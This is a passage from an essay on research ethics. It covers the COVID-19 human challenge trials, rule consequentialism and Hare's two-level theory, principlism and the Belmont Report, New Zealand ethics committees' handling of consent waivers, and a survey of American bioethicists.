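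The duties that Lazar describes forbid less than this suggests. His examples of what they forbid include neglecting your own children so that more children elsewhere get loving care, and breaking a promise so that other people break fewer. In both cases you would breach a duty of your own. A journalist who exposes an abusive experiment, or a committee that refuses to approve one, need not breach any duty. The researcher has no right to abuse his subjects, so the journalist and the committee don't wrong him by interfering. A Kantian can therefore easily say that other people *may* intervene.

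It is harder to show that committees *must* act. Their members have accepted the job of protecting participants, so they owe it to them to do it properly. Kant also held that people need a state to secure their rights, since otherwise everyone's freedom depends on the goodwill of whoever is stronger. This gives courts and legally established committees a duty to act, even though their members did nothing wrong themselves.

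The hardest case is a stranger in another country who has no official role. Kant thought that everyone has a duty to help others but is largely free to decide whom to help and when. A Kantian might have to admit that the stranger does nothing wrong if she ignores the experiment and gives her time to a famine charity. Eyal is right that many human rights activists would want a stronger duty. But a utilitarian would also send her to the famine charity if she could do more good there.

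### The COVID-19 challenge trials

In March 2021, researchers in London began deliberately infecting volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19. Killingley, Mann and colleagues report on the trial, the first of its kind, in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. The 36 volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 29, and had no known history of infection or vaccination. The researchers excluded people with known risk factors for severe disease, put drops containing the virus into the volunteers' noses, and kept them in separate hospital rooms for at least 14 days.

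The team had no directly comparable safety data and did not fully understand the long-term effects of COVID-19, so it proceeded in steps. It started with three volunteers, then added seven more. Any of these ten who became infected received the antiviral drug remdesivir early, as a precaution. After a safety board reviewed the results, the team stopped the early treatment and again started with only three people. The dose of virus was a tenth of the starting dose that a World Health Organization advisory group had recommended. The researchers also had an antibody treatment ready in case anyone became seriously ill, but never needed it.

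Two volunteers turned out to have developed antibodies before they received the virus. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected, and 16 of those had mild to moderate symptoms. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

Many volunteers lost some of their sense of smell. Killingley and colleagues reported 12 in their preprint and 15 in the published version, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022). After six months, five people still reported a problem, though a test could measure it in only one. The researchers also tested the volunteers' thinking for about a year. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* found small lasting differences between infected and uninfected volunteers, although the volunteers did not complain of lasting problems with their thinking.

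The absence of serious events in 36 people provides little evidence about the risk of rare ones. If the true risk had been 1 in 200 per person, a trial of this size would have had about an 83 percent chance of finishing without a serious event. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the risk was nearer to 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. Killingley and colleagues acknowledge that only larger studies can detect rare events. The better reason to expect a low risk was that young people who caught the virus in ordinary life usually had a mild illness.

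Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, describe a second trial, in Oxford, with 36 people who had already had COVID-19. The researchers raised the dose in steps to 10,000 times the original but could not produce a sustained infection. Five volunteers had a brief infection, and again nobody had a serious adverse event. After leaving quarantine, 14 of the 36 caught the omicron variant in ordinary life. A fair estimate of the risk a challenge trial adds has to allow for the chance that volunteers would have caught the disease anyway.

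Supporters of the trials argued that researchers can control the dose and know the exact time of infection only if they infect volunteers deliberately. Studies of people who catch the virus from someone at home almost always begin too late to observe the first days of infection. Killingley and colleagues wrote that benefits to society could "offset the personal risks" to volunteers. This is a utilitarian argument, but they also obtained written consent from every volunteer. Opponents replied that too little was known about the long-term risks for anyone to explain them properly to a volunteer.

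Many supporters had hoped that the trials would speed up the first vaccines, but the trials began too late for that. Britain had been vaccinating people since December 2020. The London trial still produced useful knowledge. It showed that infected people can carry large amounts of virus without symptoms, and that some still shed live virus 12 days after exposure. Killingley and colleagues calculated that testing people twice a week with rapid tests would detect an infection before 70 to 80 percent of the live virus had appeared. Christopher Chiu, who helped to lead the trial, later said that its results had shaped British policy on how often to test. A utilitarian would want to know how many infections this prevented, but nobody seems to have a good estimate.

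### International guidance

International guidelines allow challenge trials under strict conditions. In May 2020 the World Health Organization published criteria for COVID-19 challenge trials. Under these criteria, researchers need a strong scientific justification and a reasonable expectation that the benefits will outweigh the risks. They must choose participants who face a low risk, obtain rigorous informed consent and submit the study to a specialized independent committee. According to Kalimuddin and colleagues, the British researchers designed their study in line with the organization's ethical guidance.

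*Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* notes that the London trial also followed the Declaration of Helsinki and the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. The Council's 2016 guidelines hold that some risks are too great even if the research is very valuable and well-informed adults agree to it. Their example is deliberately infecting healthy people with anthrax or Ebola. The guidelines don't give a numerical limit, so committees have to decide whether a disease is closer to a cold or to Ebola.

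Challenge trials have continued since the pandemic. By January 2026, researchers in Singapore were running one with the delta variant of the COVID-19 virus, and a trial in Bangladesh had deliberately infected volunteers with a weakened dengue virus to test a vaccine. At a June 2025 meeting in Singapore, experts on drug regulation said that challenge trials cannot yet replace large field trials for dengue vaccines. They doubted that a small study with a weakened virus could show how safe a vaccine is for all kinds of people or how well it works in ordinary life. They were willing to consider the results alongside field trials, and participants at the meeting called for a global agreement on standards so that regulators in one country could rely on a challenge trial from another.

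## Positions that combine duties with consequences, and what ethics committees do

The conditions for challenge trials draw on both theories, since they include consent and a favorable balance of benefits and risks. Some philosophers think a single view can justify this mixture, though it might just be a compromise between people who couldn't agree. Much of the advice researchers receive is mixed in the same way.

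### Choosing public rules by their results

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, defends a version of rule utilitarianism on which an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code of rules that would produce the greatest expected value if nearly everyone internalized it. To internalize a rule, a person has to do more than memorize it. It has to shape what she wants and how she acts. (Brad Hooker calls the view rule-consequentialism, since a version of it could count equality as well as well-being.)

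Hooker first considers what would happen if everyone decided how to act by calculating what would do the most good. People are biased in their own favor, and everyone knows this about everyone else. If patients believed that doctors would secretly enroll them in a study whenever the doctors convinced themselves it would do more good, sensible patients would stop confiding in doctors. A public rule that researchers must ask first gives patients an assurance that they cannot get from researchers' private calculations.

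Most act utilitarians agree that people should decide by rules like this. Hooker says that the rules also settle which acts are wrong, partly because denying this leads to odd verdicts. In one of his examples, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You follow the rule against lying and say yes, which annoys her and does slightly more harm than a lie. A rule utilitarian would say that you acted rightly, but an act utilitarian has to say that you acted wrongly by following the procedure that act utilitarians recommend. Act utilitarians may also have to say that other people should blame you, because they usually hold that blame is appropriate when it does good.

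Rule utilitarians also have to count the burden of teaching a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives an example in which a simple code A would be worth *n* units once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code B would be worth *n* + 5. Getting new generations to internalize the code subtracts 1 unit for A and 7 for B. That leaves *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so the simpler code is better. This is a reason to keep a research handbook short even if a longer one would give better answers to those who mastered it.

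No amount of teaching will reach everybody. If every researcher accepted the rules and followed them perfectly, there would be no need for rules about punishment, and presumably little need for ethics committees. Hooker therefore assumes that around 90 percent of people accept the code. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it allows for rules about how to deal with the rest.

### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

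Smart suspected that a rule utilitarian who keeps adding sensible exceptions will end up with act utilitarianism. Hooker replies that we should consider the effects of people learning a rule and relying on it, as well as the effects of their complying with it. A rule with many exceptions is hard to learn. A researcher tempted to skip consent will usually find an exception that seems to fit, and volunteers can't be sure what she will do.

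To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose researchers may skip consent whenever they judge a study to be both harmless and important. Each year they judge correctly in 20 cases, and each of these studies does 10 units of good that would otherwise be lost. They judge wrongly in 60 other cases, and each of those studies does 5 units of harm. The exception produces 200 units of good and 300 of harm, so always requiring consent is better overall, although it gives a worse result in the 20 cases.

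Now suppose a committee has to approve each exception in advance. If it catches 50 of the 60 mistakes and lets all the good studies through, the harm falls to 50 units. The exception is then worth having as long as the burden of the committee's work is less than 150 units. So a rule utilitarian could well support something like the practice in many countries, where researchers must ask for consent unless a committee waives the requirement.

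This seems a good answer to the collapse objection, but it depends on facts about people. The less biased researchers are, and the more easily they learn complicated rules, the closer the best code comes to act utilitarianism. Some critics find this dependence troubling, because they think the rule against experimenting on unwilling patients would hold even if human nature were different.

Robert Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents a dilemma in which rule utilitarianism either collapses or looks inconsistent, because it forbids some acts that would do the most good. Hooker answers that rule utilitarians aren't committed to doing the most good. They hold only that we should select rules by their results and that those rules determine what is wrong. Hooker's own argument for the theory has no utilitarian premise. He starts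 from ordinary convictions about promises, lies and injuries, much as Ross did, and argues that rule utilitarianism fits them at least as well as any rival and explains them by a single impartial principle.

*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* concludes that the objection is serious but not fatal, and that we have to compare the theory as a whole with its rivals. Hooker shows that the theory does not contradict itself. But someone who became a utilitarian because she thought that only well-being matters has little reason to follow him, since his argument relies on the convictions that Smart was willing to give up. The theory is probably more attractive to people who already sympathize with Ross and want to know what Ross's duties have in common.

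Smart's charge of rule worship is easier to answer, because Hooker's code includes a rule to prevent disasters that overrides the other rules. This rule doesn't turn the theory into act utilitarianism, because an act utilitarian would deceive participants for even a slight gain, while the disaster rule applies only when far more is at stake. In practice, the disaster rule works a lot like threshold deontology and is vague in the same way.

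Another worry is that following a rule may be pointless when hardly anyone else does. A research team might see no reason to avoid using secret accounts on a forum that is already full of bots. Derek Parfit, another philosopher who defended rule utilitarianism, replied that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good at all. That rule wouldn't excuse the team, because each user it leaves alone is one fewer person deceived.

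### Two levels of thinking

R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, combined rules and consequences differently in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple, well-learned rules and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they reason as act utilitarians to choose the rules, revise them, and decide what to do when rules conflict. Hare kept the act utilitarian criterion of rightness throughout, so the rules are only a means of getting good results.

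This helps explain how research guidance develops. A student interviewing patients shouldn't be working out whether confidentiality maximizes well-being, but the people who revise the handbook should ask whether its rules protect patients, and whether a twelve-page consent form does any good if nobody reads it.

Hare's view also allows different rules for different people. Hooker points out that an act utilitarian recommends to each person whichever procedure would work best for that person, so a cautious researcher with thirty years' experience might have more freedom than a beginner. Rule utilitarians want one public code for everyone. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, act utilitarians mostly ignore such differences in practice, which is convenient for a funder that has to advise thousands of researchers.

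It is hard to know when to stop following the rules. A researcher who moves to the critical level whenever a rule gets in her way loses the rule's protection against her own bias, but if she never does so, she will follow the rule even when it leads to catastrophe.

Hare can say that how often people make mistakes tells them how reluctant to be. Suppose that breaking the consent rule really would do more good in 10 of every 1,000 studies. A researcher recognizes 9 of the 10, but she also wrongly sees an exception in 50 of the other 990. That is a fairly low error rate, about 5 percent. Yet of the 59 times that she thinks she has found an exception, she is right only 9 times, or about 15 percent. If each correct exception gains *G* units of well-being and each mistaken one loses *L*, acting on her judgment pays only if:

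9 × *G* > 50 × *L*

So she should trust her judgment only when the gain, *G*, would be more than about five and a half times the harm of being mistaken, *L*.

This is a sensible reply, but, as with thresholds, it would be better for someone other than the researcher to decide, before the study begins, whether an exception is justified. That works for most research, but it doesn't help a doctor in the middle of an emergency trial who has nobody to ask. Hare can offer her little more than the advice to be careful.

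Another of Hooker's objections applies to anyone who pairs rules for deciding with an act utilitarian criterion. One procedure might lead to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 disasters, while another leads to 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. The second may well produce more good overall, so an act utilitarian should recommend it, even though everyone who uses it acts wrongly every time. Hare's defenders could accept this and say that "wrong" here means only "not quite the best", but then a researcher would learn little from a committee telling her that she acted wrongly.

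### Principles from both theories

Most research guidance doesn't rest on a single ethical theory. The Belmont Report, which an American national commission wrote in the 1970s after the public learned about abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing participants fairly. *Points of contention* (Ballantyne, Moore and colleagues, 2020) cites the report as an explicit statement of the view that committees need to reason about both duties and consequences.

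The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts these principles to research on computers and networks, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also widens the range of research that needs ethical attention, because researchers should ask whether a study could harm people, not only whether it has human subjects. The question about harm would have been a better one to ask about the University of Minnesota's Linux study.

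The best-known list of principles in medicine comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in the 1970s by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Their four principles are autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. As *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* explains, they think the principles belong to a common morality, made up of norms "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact". *Spanning our differences* traces this approach, now called principlism, to Ross's prima facie duties.

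Principlism is especially useful to a committee because its members don't have to agree about moral theory. A Kantian and a utilitarian may want consent for different reasons, and having to settle that disagreement first would stall the review. A list of principles lets them review the study without settling it, and also makes them less likely to overlook something, such as whether all the risk falls on poor patients.

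A list of principles doesn't settle which one takes priority when they conflict. In the harmless study of leftover blood, respect for persons is a reason to ask the patients, and beneficence is a reason to proceed with the research. Two committee members can both appeal to the Belmont Report and vote differently, as they could if they both appealed to Ross's duties.

Beauchamp and Childress propose making the principles more specific before balancing them. "Respect autonomy" is too vague to settle cases on its own. It becomes more useful as a guideline that allows researchers to use identifiable samples without consent only if asking is impracticable, the patients won't suffer, and the study is important enough. A committee can then apply the guideline without working out from scratch how much weight to give autonomy.

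That helps a good deal, but whoever writes the guideline has to do the weighing, and may leave some of it for later by using a word like "impracticable". Researchers and committees in New Zealand disagreed about that word.

### Committees and researchers in New Zealand

Ballantyne and colleagues studied research that uses tissue or health records left over from ordinary care. In 2016 and 2017 they held interviews and focus groups with 42 participants, including members of all four national ethics committees, 13 researchers who had asked to do without consent, and five surgeons and pathologists. The national guidelines at the time allowed research on identifiable records without consent if three conditions held:

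- Asking would cause unnecessary anxiety, damage the science, or be impossible in practice because of the number or age of the records.
- The study would not disadvantage the patients, their relatives or any group.
- The public interest in the study outweighed the public interest in privacy.

Researchers tended to weigh these considerations together. They thought they could go ahead without consent if a study was important and getting consent would be expensive. One researcher compared the good the study might do for future patients with the harm to women already treated, and concluded that the team had a moral obligation to do the study without individual consent.

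Most committee members took the conditions in order, considering the benefits only if the researchers had a satisfactory explanation for why they couldn't ask the patients for consent. One member remembered a study that would have saved people and was good in every other way, "but you just can't justify getting people's tissue without consent".

Committees and researchers also disagreed about cost. The guidelines didn't mention it, and committees mostly refused to consider it. One member said that putting cost over people's rights was a slippery slope, and another suspected that a researcher who couldn't afford to ask for consent might not be competent to run the study. Researchers thought it absurd to call consent practicable when nobody would pay for it. None of the researchers whom a committee had told to go back to patients was convinced that it was necessary, though about half of the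 researchers found the review process constructive overall.

Committees and researchers each saw harms that the other tended to miss. Committees worried about stigma, and one group mentioned the "warrior gene" affair, in which a genetic study led to reports that Māori carried a gene for violence. No researcher thought stigma was a real danger in their own project. Researchers worried more about old samples that might have helped somebody but that nobody was allowed to examine.

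Ballantyne and colleagues describe the researchers' reasoning as more consequentialist and the committees' as more deontological. That fits much of what people said, but the order in which they asked questions is weak evidence of which theory they held. Committees have a legal duty to apply the guidelines, as Ballantyne and colleagues acknowledge. Some members also defended consent by its results, and one warned that a study which destroyed patients' trust would be a "short term benefit for long term loss", which a rule utilitarian could have said. An act utilitarian could also want committees to ask about consent first, because researchers overestimate how well their own studies will turn out.

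The sample was small and came from one country, and dissatisfied researchers may have been keener to take part. One investigator had served on one of the committees for years. Even so, the committee members who were also researchers gave more weight to benefits and were more willing to consider cost, so people's jobs may affect how they reason about the same guidelines.

### One application, two methods

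A hypothetical application shows what difference the order makes. A surgeon with no funding wants to test 400 tumor samples from recent operations to find out which patients need chemotherapy. The hospital has every patient's phone number, but a nurse would need three months to call them all. In this example, the study would increase well-being by 100 units, using the samples without asking would reduce it by 5, and asking would reduce it by 25.

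If the surgeon weighs everything together, she should get the waiver whether or not someone pays for the nurse. If someone does, a study with consent is worth 100 − 25 = 75 units, while a study without consent is worth 100 − 5 = 95. If nobody does, insisting on consent means no study and no benefit.

A committee that starts with consent asks whether the patients can be reached. A nurse could phone them, so the committee refuses the waiver without considering the benefits. It would refuse even if the study were worth 10,000 units.

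The committee could keep the same order but consider cost when deciding whether consent is practicable. The surgeon can't afford the nurse, so the committee would go on to the other conditions and probably grant the waiver. The table adds two applications. In one, the samples are forty years old, nobody can trace the patients, and the study is worth only 3 units. In the other, the surgeon has the money and asking costs just 6 units, because the hospital can email everybody.

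| Application | Weigh everything together | Consent first, ignoring cost | Consent first, counting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important study, no money to ask | Waiver | No waiver | Waiver |
| Minor study, untraceable patients | No waiver | No waiver | No waiver |
| Important study, asking is affordable | Waiver | No waiver | No waiver |

The dispute about the unfunded study is therefore largely about what "impracticable" means, so a committee could change its answer without changing its moral theory. The disagreement about the affordable study is deeper. Skipping consent scores 95 there and asking for it scores 94, so someone who only adds up costs and benefits should skip it. The committee still wants the surgeon to ask, because it treats consent as something the patients are owed whenever she can reasonably obtain it.

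Ballantyne and colleagues point out a drawback of waiving consent because it would cost too much to obtain. Researchers without any money would easily qualify for a waiver, while a team that had won a competitive grant would find it harder, even though independent experts had already judged its project worthwhile. International guidelines nevertheless accept prohibitive expense as a reason to waive consent. Ballantyne and colleagues also think resources should count, along with the value of the study and the risk to patients, but they don't say which moral theory is better.

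They had the impression that hearing about the two styles of reasoning helped committee members understand why they kept clashing with researchers. An applicant who knows that a committee will start with consent can explain the phone calls and the budget first, instead of writing three pages about the benefits. Regulators could also help by saying clearly whether cost counts.

### What bioethicists believe

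*Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of American bioethicists who had presented at the field's main US conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a training program. Of the 1,713 contacted, 824 replied. The respondents' moral theories predicted their views on particular issues. They may have applied their theories to these issues, or they may have chosen theories that fit the views they already held.

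PhilArchive, an online library of philosophy papers, lists more than a dozen replies to the survey. In one, *Disrespect for Deontology*, Samuel Reis-Dennis notes that deontology is now the least accepted of the major approaches. According to Cranston's *At the Table or On the Menu* (2024), the alternatives included consequentialism, virtue ethics, the ethics of care and principlism.

Bioethicists have not stopped believing in rights. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, report that respondents to the American survey agreed most that a clinician may not treat a competent adult who refuses life-saving care. For a deontologist, this is an excellent example of a right that holds against a large benefit, though here the benefit is the patient's own. People can accept such rights without calling themselves deontologists,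 for example if they are principlists or utilitarians who agree with Mill.

The respondents were much more willing to make trade-offs involving animals. Seventy percent thought it permissible to trade human welfare against animal welfare. When asked how many chimpanzee deaths, up to 1,000, it would be acceptable to cause in order to prevent one expected human death, they gave a median answer of 14. This looks similar to the division Nozick described between animals and people.

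*Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research* later reported the survey's results on research ethics, including questions about challenge trials, research without explicit consent, payments to participants and the publication of dangerous findings. Most respondents opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. They were divided about whether to restrict pregnant adults' participation in research, and about whether a trial in a poor country may offer participants only the standard of care available there. Their answers again correlated with their broader moral views, as well as with their gender and academic discipline.

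These answers may not represent the whole field. Ellen Fox and Jason Wasserman raised the problem of coverage error, a mismatch between the list of people a survey draws on and the group it is supposed to describe. Robert Cranston, writing for a Christian medical association, complained that the sample favored secular academics and pointed out that 87 percent of the respondents were liberal, compared with 25 percent of Americans. Räsänen and colleagues recruited through bioethics journals instead, and their 200 respondents gave similar answers on several of the same topics. But most of those respondents were also scholars, so their answers do little to address Cranston's objection.

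Even a perfect sample wouldn't show whether deontology is true. Cranston quotes a caution from the survey that consensus on a topic "does not necessarily mean it is rightly settled". Still, Ross and Hooker both treat people's considered convictions as evidence in ethics, so on their approach it should matter somewhat that nearly all bioethicists would respect a patient's refusal. How much it matters depends on whether the bioethicists reached that view independently or learned it from the same textbooks, which we can't learn from a survey of their opinions.
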